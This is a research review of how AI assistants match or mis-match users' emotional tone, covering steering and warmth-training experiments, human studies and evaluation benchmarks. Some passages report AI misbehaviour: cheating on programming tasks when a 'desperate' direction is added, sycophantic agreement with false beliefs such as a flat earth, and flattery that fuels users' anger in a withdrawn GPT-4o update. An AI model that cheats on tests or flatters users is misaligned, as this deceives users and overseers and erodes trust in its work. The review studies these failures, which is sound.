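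In one example, a user believed that their paintings predicted the future and was scared to paint disasters. Without steering, Claude explained how coincidences can seem meaningful, suggested testing the belief by sealing a dated painting with a witness, and acknowledged that the fear was real. With "loving" added, it called the paintings "a profound gift" and encouraged the user to paint hopeful scenes instead. With "loving" subtracted, it gave much the same explanation as it did without steering, but more bluntly. With "calm" subtracted, it swore at the user and told them in capital letters to see a psychiatrist.

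Making an assistant calm and caring, like Version C, can therefore also make it more likely to agree with the user. It doesn't always, since Claude's ordinary reply was calm, acknowledged the fear and still disagreed. Steering with the "loving" direction may also make the model more accepting as well as more affectionate, because the direction comes from stories about loving characters, who presumably tend to accept what other people tell them.

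A related experiment shows that emotion inside the model can affect its behaviour without appearing in its wording. The researchers gave Claude programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating. Cheating rose from about 5% to 70% of attempts as they moved from subtracting the "desperate" direction to adding it, yet the text in the example they describe contained no clear sign of desperation. An assistant whose tone stays steady may therefore still be behaving badly. None of this implies that Claude feels anything, and Sofroniew and colleagues don't claim that it does.

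### Training models to sound warm

Developers are more likely to change an assistant's tone by training it than by steering it. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested the effects of such training on GPT-4o and four open models. They took real conversations with language models, rewrote the replies to sound warmer, and trained each model on the result. The rewriting instructions, included in the earlier preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), were to keep the same facts and nearly the same length while adding empathy, reassurance and validation of the user's feelings, in the style of a trusted friend.

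The original and warm versions then answered questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm versions' error rate was 7.43 percentage points higher on average. The increase ranged from 4.9 points for general knowledge to 8.6 for medicine. The increases of 10 to 30 points in the abstract must refer to particular models or conditions, since none of these averages is that high.

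The gap in error rates between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 percentage points when the user's message expressed sadness. Anger and happiness had no reliable effect on the gap, and it shrank to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. The warm models were also more likely to accept a mistaken belief. In one example, a user who was feeling down thought the earth was flat. The original model corrected the mistake, but the warm model said it was sorry to hear about the user's mood and agreed that the earth was flat. When messages contained both an emotion and a mistaken belief, the warm models' error rate was 12.1 points higher than the originals'.

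These figures compare warm models with the originals, so they don't show how much sadness affects an ordinary model. Other evidence suggests the effect on accuracy is small. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026), adding an emotional sentence to a question usually changed accuracy only slightly, and stronger wording made little further difference. The effects were clearest on questions about social situations. The danger in the warmth experiment therefore seems to come mainly from combining a sad user with a model trained to be warm.

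Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations for the warm models' increase in errors. Because any retraining can damage a model, they also trained three of the five models on replies rewritten in a cold style, which was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. The warm models also kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from a drop in knowledge in the smallest model. Their replies were shorter, but the increase in errors was still 6.99 points after adjusting for length. Instructing models to be warmer, without retraining them, also produced signs of the same problem.

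The experiment can't show which part of warmth caused the errors. It didn't score valence or arousal, and the rewriting changed empathy, reassurance, informality and closeness at once. The instruction to validate feelings may matter most. A model trained on thousands of replies that validate what users feel could easily learn to validate what they believe, especially if few of those replies correct anyone. Training another version on warm replies that clearly correct the user's mistakes would show whether the tone itself causes errors or the models had learned to agree.

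## Studies of people talking with machines that adapt to them

The experiments on language models scored the replies but didn't measure their effect on readers. A warm reply might contain more mistakes and still calm a frightened student. Other researchers have studied how a machine's tone affects people by having them talk with chatbots, robots and a virtual counsellor. Only some of these machines adapted to the user's emotion. The others kept one friendly or neutral tone throughout, so studies of them test warmth rather than matching.

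### Mood straight after a conversation

Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*, asked 334 people to chat with a language-model chatbot about topics such as gratitude, regret or a time they had felt depressed. Each person had three conversations of about five minutes and rated their happiness from 0 to 100 after each one. Another 193 people wrote journal entries on the same topics. On nine of the twelve topics, the chatbot group reported being happier than the journal group, and the difference was larger for unpleasant topics.

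The chatbot partly matched its users. A separate language model rated the sentiment of everything each side wrote from 0 to 10, and the tracking slope was 0.59. According to the fitted line, a user who scored 2 would get replies scoring about 5 (neutral), and one who scored 8 would get replies scoring between 8 and 9. This resembles Version C's valence in the failed exam.

The experiment can't show that this partial matching made people happier, because the chatbot's tone was the same kind of mixture for everyone. The comparison with journals is also weaker than it seems, because the entries averaged 12 words and took about a minute. Someone who has just written a dozen words about being depressed will probably feel worse than someone who has had four more minutes to move on, so a chatbot that changed the subject might have helped as much.

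The sentiment of people's messages rose by 0.94 points per exchange on unpleasant topics, which Heffner and colleagues interpret as people drifting toward the chatbot's more positive tone. But sentiment fell by 0.37 points per exchange on pleasant topics, so both changes may only reflect people starting with extreme messages and then writing more ordinary ones.

The same data do suggest that register is a rough guide to mood. The researchers used the chats to fit a formula that predicted happiness from the sentiment of people's messages. When they applied it to the journals, its predictions correlated at 0.47 with people's average happiness ratings, although its only input was the sentiment of a very short entry.

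### Machines that seem empathetic

*Listening and Mirroring* (Gomez, Khan and colleagues, 2026) separately varied two things that usually go together, acknowledging an emotion and copying it. Twenty people talked in virtual reality with an animated counsellor whose words came from a language model. Its replies either validated and reflected what the person had said or stayed professional and neutral. It also either copied the person's smiles, lowered brows, head tilts and slouching, with a delay of a few seconds, or did not. Each person tried all four combinations and rated the counsellor on twelve traits, such as warm and supportive. The table shows the average empathy scores.

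| Counsellor's replies | Without physical mimicry | With physical mimicry |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 42.0 | 46.8 |
| Attuned | 50.9 | 51.7 |

Attuned words raised the score by about 7 points on average and physical mimicry by about 3, but only the effect of the words was statistically reliable. A small benefit of mimicry could easily go undetected with only 20 people, especially as some hardly smiled or moved, which left the counsellor little to copy. Still, it seems to help more when a machine reflects what people say than when it reflects their faces. Gomez and colleagues didn't score the valence or arousal of the replies, so the attuned ones may also have matched the person's mood more closely in tone.

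Buracchio and colleagues tested emotional alignment with NAO, a small humanoid robot that interviewed students about exams, sleep and coffee. For one group, software detected the main emotion in each answer and chose one of eight emotional versions of the robot's next line. The other group heard a neutral version. The analysis included 34 of the 42 students who took part.

The students rated the aligned robot higher for emotional responsiveness (29.1 against 22.3), understanding and trust. But alignment had no overall effect on how much emotion the students expressed or how much they disclosed about themselves, and it didn't reliably persuade them to accept the robot's views on sleep and caffeine.

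Even the higher ratings may not come from the robot's words, because the aligned robot's eyes changed colour with each emotion while the neutral robot's eyes stayed off. The researchers also dropped three interviews from the aligned group because the robot had misread the student too often. The remaining students' emotions were therefore easier to detect, whereas an assistant in ordinary use also has to answer people whose emotions are harder to detect. Some of the statistics are also wrong. The paper reports that students attributed more intentions to the aligned robot, with a p-value of 0.048, but the test result it gives corresponds to about 0.25.

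Pang and colleagues asked whether people recovered from distress. Five people each talked for five minutes with two versions of the robot Misty II. One version based its replies on the person's words alone. The other also received scores for the emotion in those words, in the person's face and in its own previous behaviour. With the emotion scores, the average rating rose from 4.75 to 5.10 out of 7, and agreement with "After the conversation, I felt better" rose from 4.0 to 4.8. The researchers report no significance tests, and with only five people, one person's answers could move an average by several tenths of a point.

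Recovery was measured as the share of user turns with negative valence that were followed by a less negative user turn. This share was 72% with the simpler robot and 100% with the adaptive one. Yet across all turns, people's valence fell slightly with the adaptive robot and rose slightly with the simpler one. Both results can be true because the recovery measure ignores every turn that starts out positive. The measure is also easy to satisfy. If a person says "It was a terrible week" and then answers the robot's question with "Yes", that counts as recovery because "Yes" is not a negative word in the word list.

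These machines differ from text assistants in ways that may matter. Several people who used the virtual reality counsellor complained that it interrupted them when they paused to think, which made even an attuned reply seem inattentive. A text assistant can't interrupt in that way, but it also has no posture or voice to make up for a badly worded reply.

*Exploring Emotion-Sensitive LLM-Based Conversational AI* (2025) provides some evidence from chatbots without bodies. People who used an emotionally sensitive chatbot rated it as more supportive, trustworthy, capable and knowledgeable than people who used an insensitive one rated theirs. In the training experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, warmer models made more mistakes. If tone alone can make a chatbot seem more knowledgeable, there is a risk that users might trust a chatbot more as it becomes less reliable.

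### Tone in customer service

*Touch Your Heart* (2018), a paper on a customer-care chatbot that can use different tones, summarises earlier findings on how customer service agents should sound. Cheerful language could increase customers' positive emotions, an apologetic tone improved their satisfaction, and an empathetic tone increased trust and reduced stress. Since all three tones helped, the findings may mostly show that customers dislike a flat reply. They do not establish which tone suits a customer who is already furious.

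*A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) tested whether an agent can steer a customer's mood. It used the "Wizard of Oz" method, in which a hidden human operator plays the part of the machine. The operators tried to bring each conversation to a positive, neutral or negative end, and succeeded in 51.8%, 49.0% and 51.3% of cases respectively. Customers' emotions developed similarly whether the operator aimed for a positive or a neutral end, and the operators said the two were hard to tell apart in practice.

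The extra effort brought little extra improvement, which is mild evidence against Version B's constant cheerfulness. But this result doesn't test matching, because an operator who wants a customer to leave unhappy can be unhelpful as well as gloomy, so the negative endings may have had little to do with tone. A direct test would give equally angry customers the same solution in a cheerful, neutral or equally annoyed tone.

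### Whether people copy the machine

If people copied an assistant's tone, an assistant could calm them just by sounding calm. *Mind the Style* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2026) looked for this copying in an experiment where 470 people had to find an embassy on a map. A friendly chatbot guided 155 of them, a direct chatbot guided 157, and the other 158 read written instructions. Both chatbots used GPT-4.1 and gave the same route.

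People were more satisfied with the friendly chatbot, which scored 101.9 against 95.9 on a scale from 19 to 133. Its users were also more likely to find the embassy (76% against 62%), though people with written instructions did best. The better performance may not be due to tone, because the friendly chatbot also repeated directions when someone seemed confused and commented on nearby landmarks, and either could help a lost person.

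Users wrote similarly to the friendly chatbot and the direct one, even though the two chatbots wrote quite differently. Both groups wrote messages of about the same length, and their style was no closer to their own chatbot's than to the other's. There was also no clear sign that users of the friendly chatbot had picked up its positive words.

A second analysis seems to contradict this, because the chatbot's and the user's word use correlated across conversations in 15 of 37 categories. For emotion words, the correlation was 0.42 with the direct chatbot and 0.24 with the friendly one, but only 0.15 when Derner and colleagues pooled all the conversations. The lower pooled figure makes sense if users didn't respond to the difference between the chatbots. The friendly one used more positive words but its users didn't, so combining the two groups weakened the correlation.

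The correlations within each group don't show whether the users adapted to the chatbot or the chatbot adapted to them. GPT-4.1 reads the user's messages before it replies, so it may have adapted to the users. The task itself could also produce correlations, and the 0.39 correlation for numbers is probably due in part to the users and the chatbot counting the same streets. The comparison between the two randomly assigned chatbots is better evidence, and it shows little copying by users in a short, practical conversation. The result might be different in a longer conversation about something personal.

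Chang and Wang report that some users adapted their style to the model. For each of over 100 word classes, they tested whether one speaker's use of the class helped predict the other's next use of it, with a threshold of p < 0.05. About one test in twenty would pass that threshold by chance, and others could pass because both speakers were discussing the same topic.

### Who follows whom in a shared story

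Writing a story together gives people more freedom to adopt or ignore a machine's emotional tone. For *Alignment, Exploration, and Novelty in Human-AI Interaction*, Fundal, Rambøll and Olsen (2025) set up three writing stations in a Danish science museum for nine days. Visitors took turns with GPT-4o to add to a story, and each new visitor continued where the last had stopped. This produced 27 stories from 768 visitor sessions and 3,230 exchanges.

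GPT-4o's emotional valence followed the visitors', but theirs showed no sign of following GPT-4o's (p = 0.93). In the terms of accommodation theory, GPT-4o converged on the visitors' tone while they maintained their own. When the researchers replaced the visitors with a second model, each model followed the other.

Part of this difference may come from the set-up. GPT-4o worked from the whole story, whereas most visitors probably read only the latest page. The model standing in for visitors also saw little of the story, and it followed its partner less closely than its partner followed it. The imbalance between the two sides was not statistically larger with people than with two models.

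The museum study also describes a "rubber-band effect". If the valence gap between a visitor and the model grew from the early to the middle part of a session, it tended to shrink from the middle to the late part, with a slope of -0.68. But noise alone would produce a similar pattern, because a middle value that is high by chance makes the gap appear to rise and then fall. Three unrelated random values with the same spread would give a slope of -0.5, so a test of whether an assistant's register gap returns to normal should compare the slope with -0.5, not zero.

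In Fundal and Bizzoni's collection, where the same person wrote throughout a story, people followed the model's valence slightly, but less than the model followed theirs. The model's valence moved in the same direction as the person's in 58.9% of turns, while the person's moved with the model's in 49.2%, about what chance would give. The four models had different usual tones, with an average valence of -0.22 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and +0.15 for Qwen 2.5, but they didn't differ reliably in how closely they followed people. The study had about 20 stories per model, so it could have missed such a difference.

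People may resist a model's mood more than they resist another person's. In *Humans Introduce, Models Elaborate*, Fundal, Bizzoni and colleagues (2026) added stories by pairs of people and by pairs of models to an expanded version of the same collection. The partners' average valence differed by 0.060 in 97 human-model pairs, 0.041 in 36 human pairs and 0.028 in 80 model pairs, so people and models settled on more distinct tones than two people did.

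The evidence on who follows whom is less clear. For each story, the researchers measured how unequally the two partners followed each other. The average was 0.61 for mixed pairs, 0.52 for human pairs and 0.50 for model pairs, but these differences weren't reliable. With only nine or ten exchanges per story, chance alone would produce an average of roughly 0.45 even if both partners always followed each other equally. People may therefore follow a model about as much as they follow each other. The moods were also fictional, so the results don't show how people respond when they are upset themselves.

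### Effects after four weeks

Almost all of these studies ended with the conversation. They often measured whether people liked the machine or found it empathetic, and some measured whether people felt better, but none included a follow-up a day or a week later. A conversation that feels good at the time may do harm later, as with co-rumination.

The main exception is a trial of 981 people that accompanied Phang and colleagues' study of ChatGPT logs. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice, for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. According to Phang and colleagues, the engaging voice was instructed to express feelings openly and "reflect the user's emotions when it feels right". The neutral voice had to keep a neutral tone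 whatever the user's emotional state.

After four weeks, and after controlling for time spent, people who used the neutral or the engaging voice were slightly less lonely than people who used text (by 0.04 and 0.03, respectively). They were also less emotionally dependent on the chatbot, by 0.07 with the neutral voice and 0.11 with the engaging one. Because each voice was compared with text, these differences reflect the effect of speaking more than that of emotional matching. There was no sign that the engaging voice did more harm than the neutral one, or much more good.

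Controlling for time spent talking may hide part of the engaging voice's effect. People talked to it for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. People who used the chatbot for longer were also lonelier and more dependent on it. If an engaging tone keeps people talking and longer use is harmful, controlling for time removes that harm from the estimate. But lonely people may simply talk for longer. The neutral voice wasn't clearly safer, since among people who talked a lot, those who used it socialised less with other people and showed more problematic use than those who used text.

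The instructions for the engaging voice called for both mirroring and a "delightful, spirited, and captivating" personality, so it isn't a clean test of matching. It combines Version A's mirroring with Version B's cheerfulness, and a benefit from one could cancel harm from the other. Most people in the trial also had little dependence for either voice to change, with an average after the first week of 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. If emotional use is concentrated in a few heavy users, as in the logs, the trial's averages could miss a serious effect on them.

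## How existing multi-turn tests score emotional tone

A test of emotional tone needs a standard to score replies against, and the companies that build assistants have published their own. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, instructs the assistant not to flatter users or agree with them all the time. When a user adds their own opinion to a question, the assistant may empathise with why they hold it but shouldn't change its position just to agree. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in 2026, also rules out flattery. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is engaging.

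Both documents separate care from agreement, but neither specifies a level of valence or arousal.

User approval is a risky standard when it is the only one. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that fell short of the company's own standard, and withdrew it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's explanation, describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and reinforced their negative emotions. OpenAI's usual tests had looked good, and the users who tried the update beforehand seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this.

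### Letting the user decide

AttuneBench, which Lubrano and colleagues built from 200 real conversations, relies on detailed judgments from users. Each participant talked with one of eight older models about a randomly chosen topic, such as debt, siblings or a breakup, for at least five exchanges. They then went back through the conversation and answered at least ten yes-or-no questions about every reply, once for what it had done and once for what they would have liked it to do. The model used these answers to write a second reply. The participant wrote a third, which was the reply they would have wanted to receive, and compared all three in pairs.

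Eleven newer models then read the conversations turn by turn and predicted which reply the participant had preferred in each pair. Random guessing would be correct half the time. Claude Opus 4.7 did best at 64.6%, followed by Opus 4.6 at 63.7%. Five of the models ranked the three replies in an order that tended to run against the participant's.

People found this difficult too. When three annotators made the same predictions for seven of the conversations, they got 50.0%, 63.1% and 72.2% right. One annotator had been the participant in one of those conversations and, weeks later, matched only 60% of their own earlier choices. A score of 65% may therefore be closer to the best achievable than it looks.

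Recognising a user's emotions barely helped models predict which reply the user wanted. Across 2,200 model-conversation pairs, accuracy at predicting preferences had a correlation of 0.03 with naming the user's emotions exactly, and -0.04 with a score that gave partial credit for near misses. Most conversations had only five or six exchanges, which makes the scores for each one noisy. Noise pulls correlations toward zero, so the real link could be stronger. But the models' averages over all 200 conversations are less noisy, and they don't suggest much of a link either. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest partial-credit score for emotions and picked the preferred reply 50.3% of the time.

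The results are weak evidence about what users in general want, because there were only eleven participants, all native English speakers in the United States. Three of them supplied 128 of the 200 conversations. Opus 4.7's accuracy ranged from 54% for one participant to 78% for another, a wider spread than between the best and worst models. The results are still reasonable evidence about which models predict these participants best. One of the two Opus models came first for seven of the eleven, so their lead doesn't come from a single person's taste.

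Comparisons between groups of participants are weaker still. The models tracked emotions less well for the five people who reported a mental health diagnosis (0.202 with partial credit, against 0.310 for the other six). Lubrano and colleagues call this their clearest finding about participants, and it held for all eleven models. But the models all read the same conversations, so their agreement doesn't make the sample any larger, and groups this small can differ in many ways besides diagnosis.

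Some of the yes-or-no questions ask whether a reply's emotional intensity was appropriate, whether it matched how serious the situation felt, and whether its wording could have intensified the emotion. A "no" to the first question could mean the reply was too heated or too flat, so the answers can't separate over-accommodation from under-accommodation. The replies that participants wrote for themselves may be more useful, since each is in a register the user chose for their own message. None of the published measures uses the valence or arousal of those replies.

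The standard itself has the weakness OpenAI ran into. If the user from the first section would rather hear that Sam really does hate them, that reply counts as the right answer, and a model loses points for predicting that they'd prefer a kinder, more accurate one.

### Letting psychologists decide

Lv and colleagues took their standard from psychologists. In the emotion-matching part of their test, a judge model reads a user's message and two replies, then picks the reply whose tone, wording and manner better suit the user's emotion. According to the instructions, the reply needn't name the emotion or mirror it exactly. An understanding but calm tone suits an angry user, but light-hearted humour doesn't. Empathy or shared sorrow suits a sad user.

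Under these instructions, the right distance depends on the kind of emotion. The reply to an angry user should be much lower in arousal, while the reply to a sad one can be close in valence. This broadly agrees with the research on quarrelling couples, where returning anger was at best a neutral sign. However, the instructions include no example for fear, the emotion the panicked student expresses.

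The examples of poor replies are all either too cheerful or too dismissive. When a woman is still sad that her boyfriend was worrying about a female classmate on her birthday, one poor reply tells her not to overthink it because staying happy matters most, and another says she should support him. The emotion-matching instructions do not explicitly penalize a flat reply. That penalty is in a separate part of the test, on empathetic understanding, which describes a good tone as "neither overly cold nor overly enthusiastic". A tester who used only the emotion-matching part might therefore accept a reply like "I understand. Here are your options".

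The judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose choices on emotion matching agreed well with those of three psychological experts (kappa = 0.77, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). GPT-5 agreed with them slightly more, at 0.82, but Lv and colleagues chose Gemini because it was steadier across the five parts that needed a judge. Gemini was also one of the nine models being compared. The researchers hid the models' names from it and showed it each pair in both orders, which reduces the risk of favouritism, but a judge may still rate a style like its own more highly.

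Length also affects the result. If the better reply has more than 300 English words, the judge reduces its margin of victory by one level, and a reply of more than 480 words has to be far better to win. There are good reasons to spare a distressed person a long answer, but the length penalty means that a low score for emotion matching doesn't always indicate a problem with tone.

Comparing replies in pairs produces only a ranking. The judge has to name a winner even when both replies are wildly cheerful, so a model could come first with a tone that no user would find fitting. Most of the items also contain a single user message. Versions A and C have almost the same register in the first exchange about the failed exam, so a test that stopped there would not show that A goes on to match the student's panic.

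### Scoring where the user's mood goes

*Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories* (Tan, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) judges the assistant's replies by their effect on the user's mood instead of by their wording. In its test, ETrajEval, GPT-4o plays a distressed user for 40 exchanges, such as an overworked project manager who feels incompetent. In some conversations, the simulated user also gets bad news, such as a harsh email from a colleague at turn 21. The assistant doesn't see the email and has to work out what happened from the user's next message.

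A smaller model rates the mood of each user message from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and the main score is the average over the conversation. Of the 18 assistants tested, Kimi K2 kept the simulated user's mood highest in English, at 49.0 on a scale of 100, just ahead of ChatGPT-4o at 48.9. A Mistral model scored lowest, at 33.9. Even with the best assistants, the user's average mood was therefore slightly more negative than positive. ChatGPT-4o's second place may be unreliable because a closely related model played the user.

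A second score is meant to reward assistants that lift a low mood and prevent relapses. The formula for single conversations multiplies each change in mood by 1 minus the mood before it, adds the results, and divides the total by the number of turns. As written, it can reward an assistant for mood swings. Suppose the user's mood rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and then falls back to 0.2. The rise adds 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.32, and the fall subtracts 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. The assistant gains 0.16 before the division, but it would have gained nothing if the mood had stayed at 0.2.

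Tan and colleagues also instructed the assistants to use particular strategies for managing emotion, so their results describe models playing a supportive role and may not reflect how the same models behave by default. On the second score, the most effective strategy in both languages was to redirect the user's attention. That may help someone who is brooding, but Burleson ranked distraction in the middle of his list of comforting messages, below helping a person talk through their feelings. Distraction also doesn't solve the user's underlying problem, such as having to resit an exam.

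In a separate check, the mood ratings matched human labels for 89.8% of the English dialogues and 74.9% of the Chinese ones. These were relatively easy cases, because the researchers had removed neutral examples and kept only those on which all the annotators agreed. Their scoring method also gives the rating model guesses about the user's previous mood, and these guesses drift toward neutral as the conversation goes on. This helps every assistant equally, so it may not affect the ranking much, but it makes an apparent recovery in the user's mood less convincing.

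In the failed-exam example, the student sends the same four messages whichever version of the assistant replies, so a test that scores only the user's messages would give A, B and C identical marks. A live test avoids this because the user can react to each reply, but here GPT-4o simulates the distressed user, and its reactions may not match a real person's. If the simulated user cheers up too readily when told that every setback is a comeback, Version B will score well.

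A rising mood is also a poor goal for some users. Every ETrajEval scenario starts with distress, where feeling better is usually an improvement. But if a user were in a delusional spiral, growing excitement would raise the same score.

### Grading spoken replies

Spoken assistants express emotion through pitch, volume and speed as well as words. *EmoS* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a ten-part test for these assistants and a model trained to grade it. One part checks whether a reply picks up on a change in the user's emotion between turns. In another, the assistant has to calm a conflict and should begin with empathy.

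Every reply gets a single grade from 1 to 4. Incoherent or mechanical replies get 1, and replies that are correct but blunt or emotionally detached get 2. Empathetic and socially appropriate replies get 3, and exceptional ones, such as those that guide the user's emotions well, get 4. This scale penalises a flat tone more clearly than the emotion-matching instructions do. However, the grade combines tone with content and doesn't show whether a poor reply was too cold or too excited.

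The trained judge gave the correct grade to 83.8% of replies, compared with 86.0% for a group of six graduate students and 54.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures measure grading accuracy, not the quality of any assistant's speech. They also come from artificial conversations, in which the language model DeepSeek-R1 wrote four replies to each user, one for each grade, and a speech program read them aloud. A judge trained on these replies could learn how DeepSeek-R1 writes a deliberately blunt reply, which may differ from how a real assistant or person sounds when blunt.

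Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and also tried the judge on 531 examples from YouTube conversations, keeping only those on which at least three of four annotators had agreed. Its accuracy fell to 62.9%, still well ahead of Gemini's 43.3%. On calming conflicts, it fell from 89.0% to 64.7%, though the reported percentages suggest that this category contains only 34 examples. A judge that misgrades more than a third of real replies is too unreliable to decide whether a particular conversation went wrong, but it might be good enough to compare averages over thousands of conversations if its mistakes don't favour one assistant.

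### Looking for escalation and flattery

*Spiral-Bench* (2025), by Sam Paech, tests assistants with excited, suggestible users, a case that mood scores handle badly. A language model plays such a user for 20 turns, and a judge model checks the assistant's replies for protective behaviours, such as pushback and de-escalation, and risky ones, such as flattery and support for delusions. An assistant that praised the user's theory of faster-than-light travel would lose points, even if the praise made the user happy.

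One of the risky behaviours is "emotional or narrative escalation", which combines two different things. An assistant can escalate a story in a calm tone, for example by adding a secret government programme to it, or it can become more excited without adding anything to the story. Both may be harmful, but only the second would show up in a register score. This category might miss Version A, as the amplification scale of Chi and colleagues would.

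The *Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) makes a more useful distinction by treating uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement as separate facets. Only excitement comes close to emotional register. Even a precise excitement score would have to be read alongside the user's message, because a level of excitement that suits good news can be jarring after bad news.

### What the tests don't compare

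The table sets the five tests that come with their own conversations side by side.

| Test | Who supplies the user's turns | Is the user's register scored? | Is the assistant's register scored? | Are the two compared over time? | Who decides what is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttuneBench, by Lubrano and colleagues | Eleven people | No, users report their feelings | Only through yes-or-no questions about tone | No | The user |
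| Emotion matching, by Lv and colleagues | Experts, with help from language models | No | Only as better or worse than another reply | No, mostly single messages | Psychologists' instructions, applied by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| ETrajEval, by Tan and colleagues | GPT-4o | Roughly, as positive or negative mood | No | No | A rule that a happier user is better |
| The *EmoS* test, by Wang and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, plus a small set from YouTube | No | Only as part of an overall grade | No | Written grading rules and human annotators |
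| Spiral-Bench | A language model | No | Only as escalation or de-escalation | No | Written rules, applied by a judge model |

No test in the table scores the valence and arousal of both speakers' messages, so none can produce a register gap or a tracking slope. ETrajEval comes closest on the user's side because it rates every user message, but it has no matching ratings for the assistant. AttuneBench has real users and records what they wanted at each turn and what they felt, but not how they expressed those feelings.

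Arousal is the more serious omission because valence alone can't distinguish panic from dejection. The emotion-matching instructions mention calmness, and the spoken test includes volume and speed, but neither reports how agitated a reply was. Yet arousal is the main difference between Versions A and C at the height of the panic.

A test that doesn't compare tone over time can also miss an assistant that gradually becomes gloomier along with its user. Each reply may suit the message it answers, so a judge who reads them one at a time could approve them all. Scoring the user's mood would show it getting worse, but the bad news in the script could be the cause. To find out whether the assistant was getting gloomier too, a tester would need scores for both the user and the assistant, along with a second conversation in which the user gets the same bad news and the assistant's tone stays steady.

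The last column matters as much as the missing scores, because the authorities can lead to different judgements of the same reply. A user may prefer to hear that they are right, a psychologist may want the reply to explore the feeling first, and changing the subject may produce a better mood score. A tester who picks one authority decides part of what counts as miscalibration before scoring any messages. None of these tests follows a person beyond the conversation, so they can't show which authority best predicts how that person will be doing a week later.

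## Building a register measure into a multi-turn test

A multi-turn test could measure the emotional distance between a user and an assistant by combining methods that researchers have so far used separately. Some of these methods have evidence behind them, but nobody has tried the whole procedure.

The tester chooses situations that call for different tones, obtains user messages for each, and scores the valence and arousal of both speakers with the same instrument. For each situation, the tester also sets a target band, the range of registers that people judge fitting, and records how far and in which direction each reply falls outside it. The tester then compares these departures with baselines and checks them against people's judgments.

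### Choosing the situations

One band can't suit every user, because research on people gives reasons to stay close to a happy speaker's tone and further from an angry speaker's. The directions in the table are hypotheses that a tester would have to confirm.

| Situation | Fitting valence | Fitting arousal | Reason | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grief or panic | Negative, but milder than the user's | Far below a panicked user's, close to a quietly grieving user's | The reply should acknowledge the feeling without adding to it | Moderate against ignoring the feeling, weak on how calm the wording should be |
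| Anger at the assistant | Close to neutral | Far below the user's | Returned anger tends to go with unhappy relationships | Moderate, but from couples |
| Anger at someone else | Slightly negative | Below the user's | The reply can recognise the anger without joining in an accusation | Weak, mostly inferred from research on distress and co-rumination |
| Ordinary joy | Positive, close to the user's | Close to the user's or a little lower | Sharing good news seems to do no harm | Moderate, from groups and couples |
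| Grandiose elation | Neutral to slightly positive | Far below the user's | Shared excitement can endorse a false belief | Weak, from logs with no comparison group |
| Plain business | Close to neutral | Low | The user wants an answer and hasn't raised a feeling | Weak, mostly designers' judgment |

*Empathic Prompting* (2025) gives a chatbot scores for the user's valence and arousal, taken from the user's face. If valence is between -1.0 and -0.6, the chatbot should sound calm, reassuring and reflective. If arousal is above 0.6, it should use shorter sentences and a faster pace. At the height of the panic about the failed exam, the student has a valence of -0.8 and an arousal of 0.9, so the chatbot would have to be reflective and hurried at once. A tester who sets separate bands for valence and arousal should check that a person can write a reply that satisfies both.

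The same rules prescribe energetic encouragement for any user with a valence above +0.6. That suits a student who has passed a resit but not a user who believes they have disproved Einstein. Both might score +0.8, so people have to label the situations from the facts. The test should also include pairs of conversations in which the users' scores are the same but their situations differ. An assistant that sounds equally thrilled in both is responding only to the user's tone.

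Plain business needs its own row because many tests reward emotional replies. *Sympatheia* (2026) describes a voice assistant that adapts to emotion, and one of its response goals is to answer helpfully without commenting on the user's emotional state. But the rating instructions reserved high scores for replies that specifically acknowledged how the user felt, so a good plain answer to a plain question would lose points.

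### Getting the user's messages

The simplest source of user turns is a recording. Chia, Wong and Pan (2026), in *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction*, tested models on 112 conversations of 20 user turns each. Each turn was one sentence from a longer message in a mental health dataset, and the next sentence was sent regardless of the model's reply. This makes the comparison fair because every model receives the same user register. But a recorded user can't object to a cold reply or stop writing, so recordings can't show an assistant and a user making each other gloomier.

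In the test by Pulipaka and colleagues, the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash plays the user, following a plan for five messages but adapting them to the assistant's replies. The length of the conversation matters, since 94% of the sycophantic failures that the judge cited came after the assistant's first reply. Sycophancy rates were stable across three simulators, but assistants failed to respond properly to users' feelings more often when the simulator was stronger, so a measure of tone might also depend on the simulator.

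Simulated users may also be too easy to please. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulators do the same customer service tasks. They compared the two groups on features such as politeness and emotional words, using a formula equivalent to the one for language style matching, multiplied by 100. The simulators were too cooperative and showed too little frustration. When the assistant made a mistake, they tended to change their approach quietly where people would have pushed back. On an overall index of resemblance to real users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. Simulators like these would rarely test how an assistant responds to anger.

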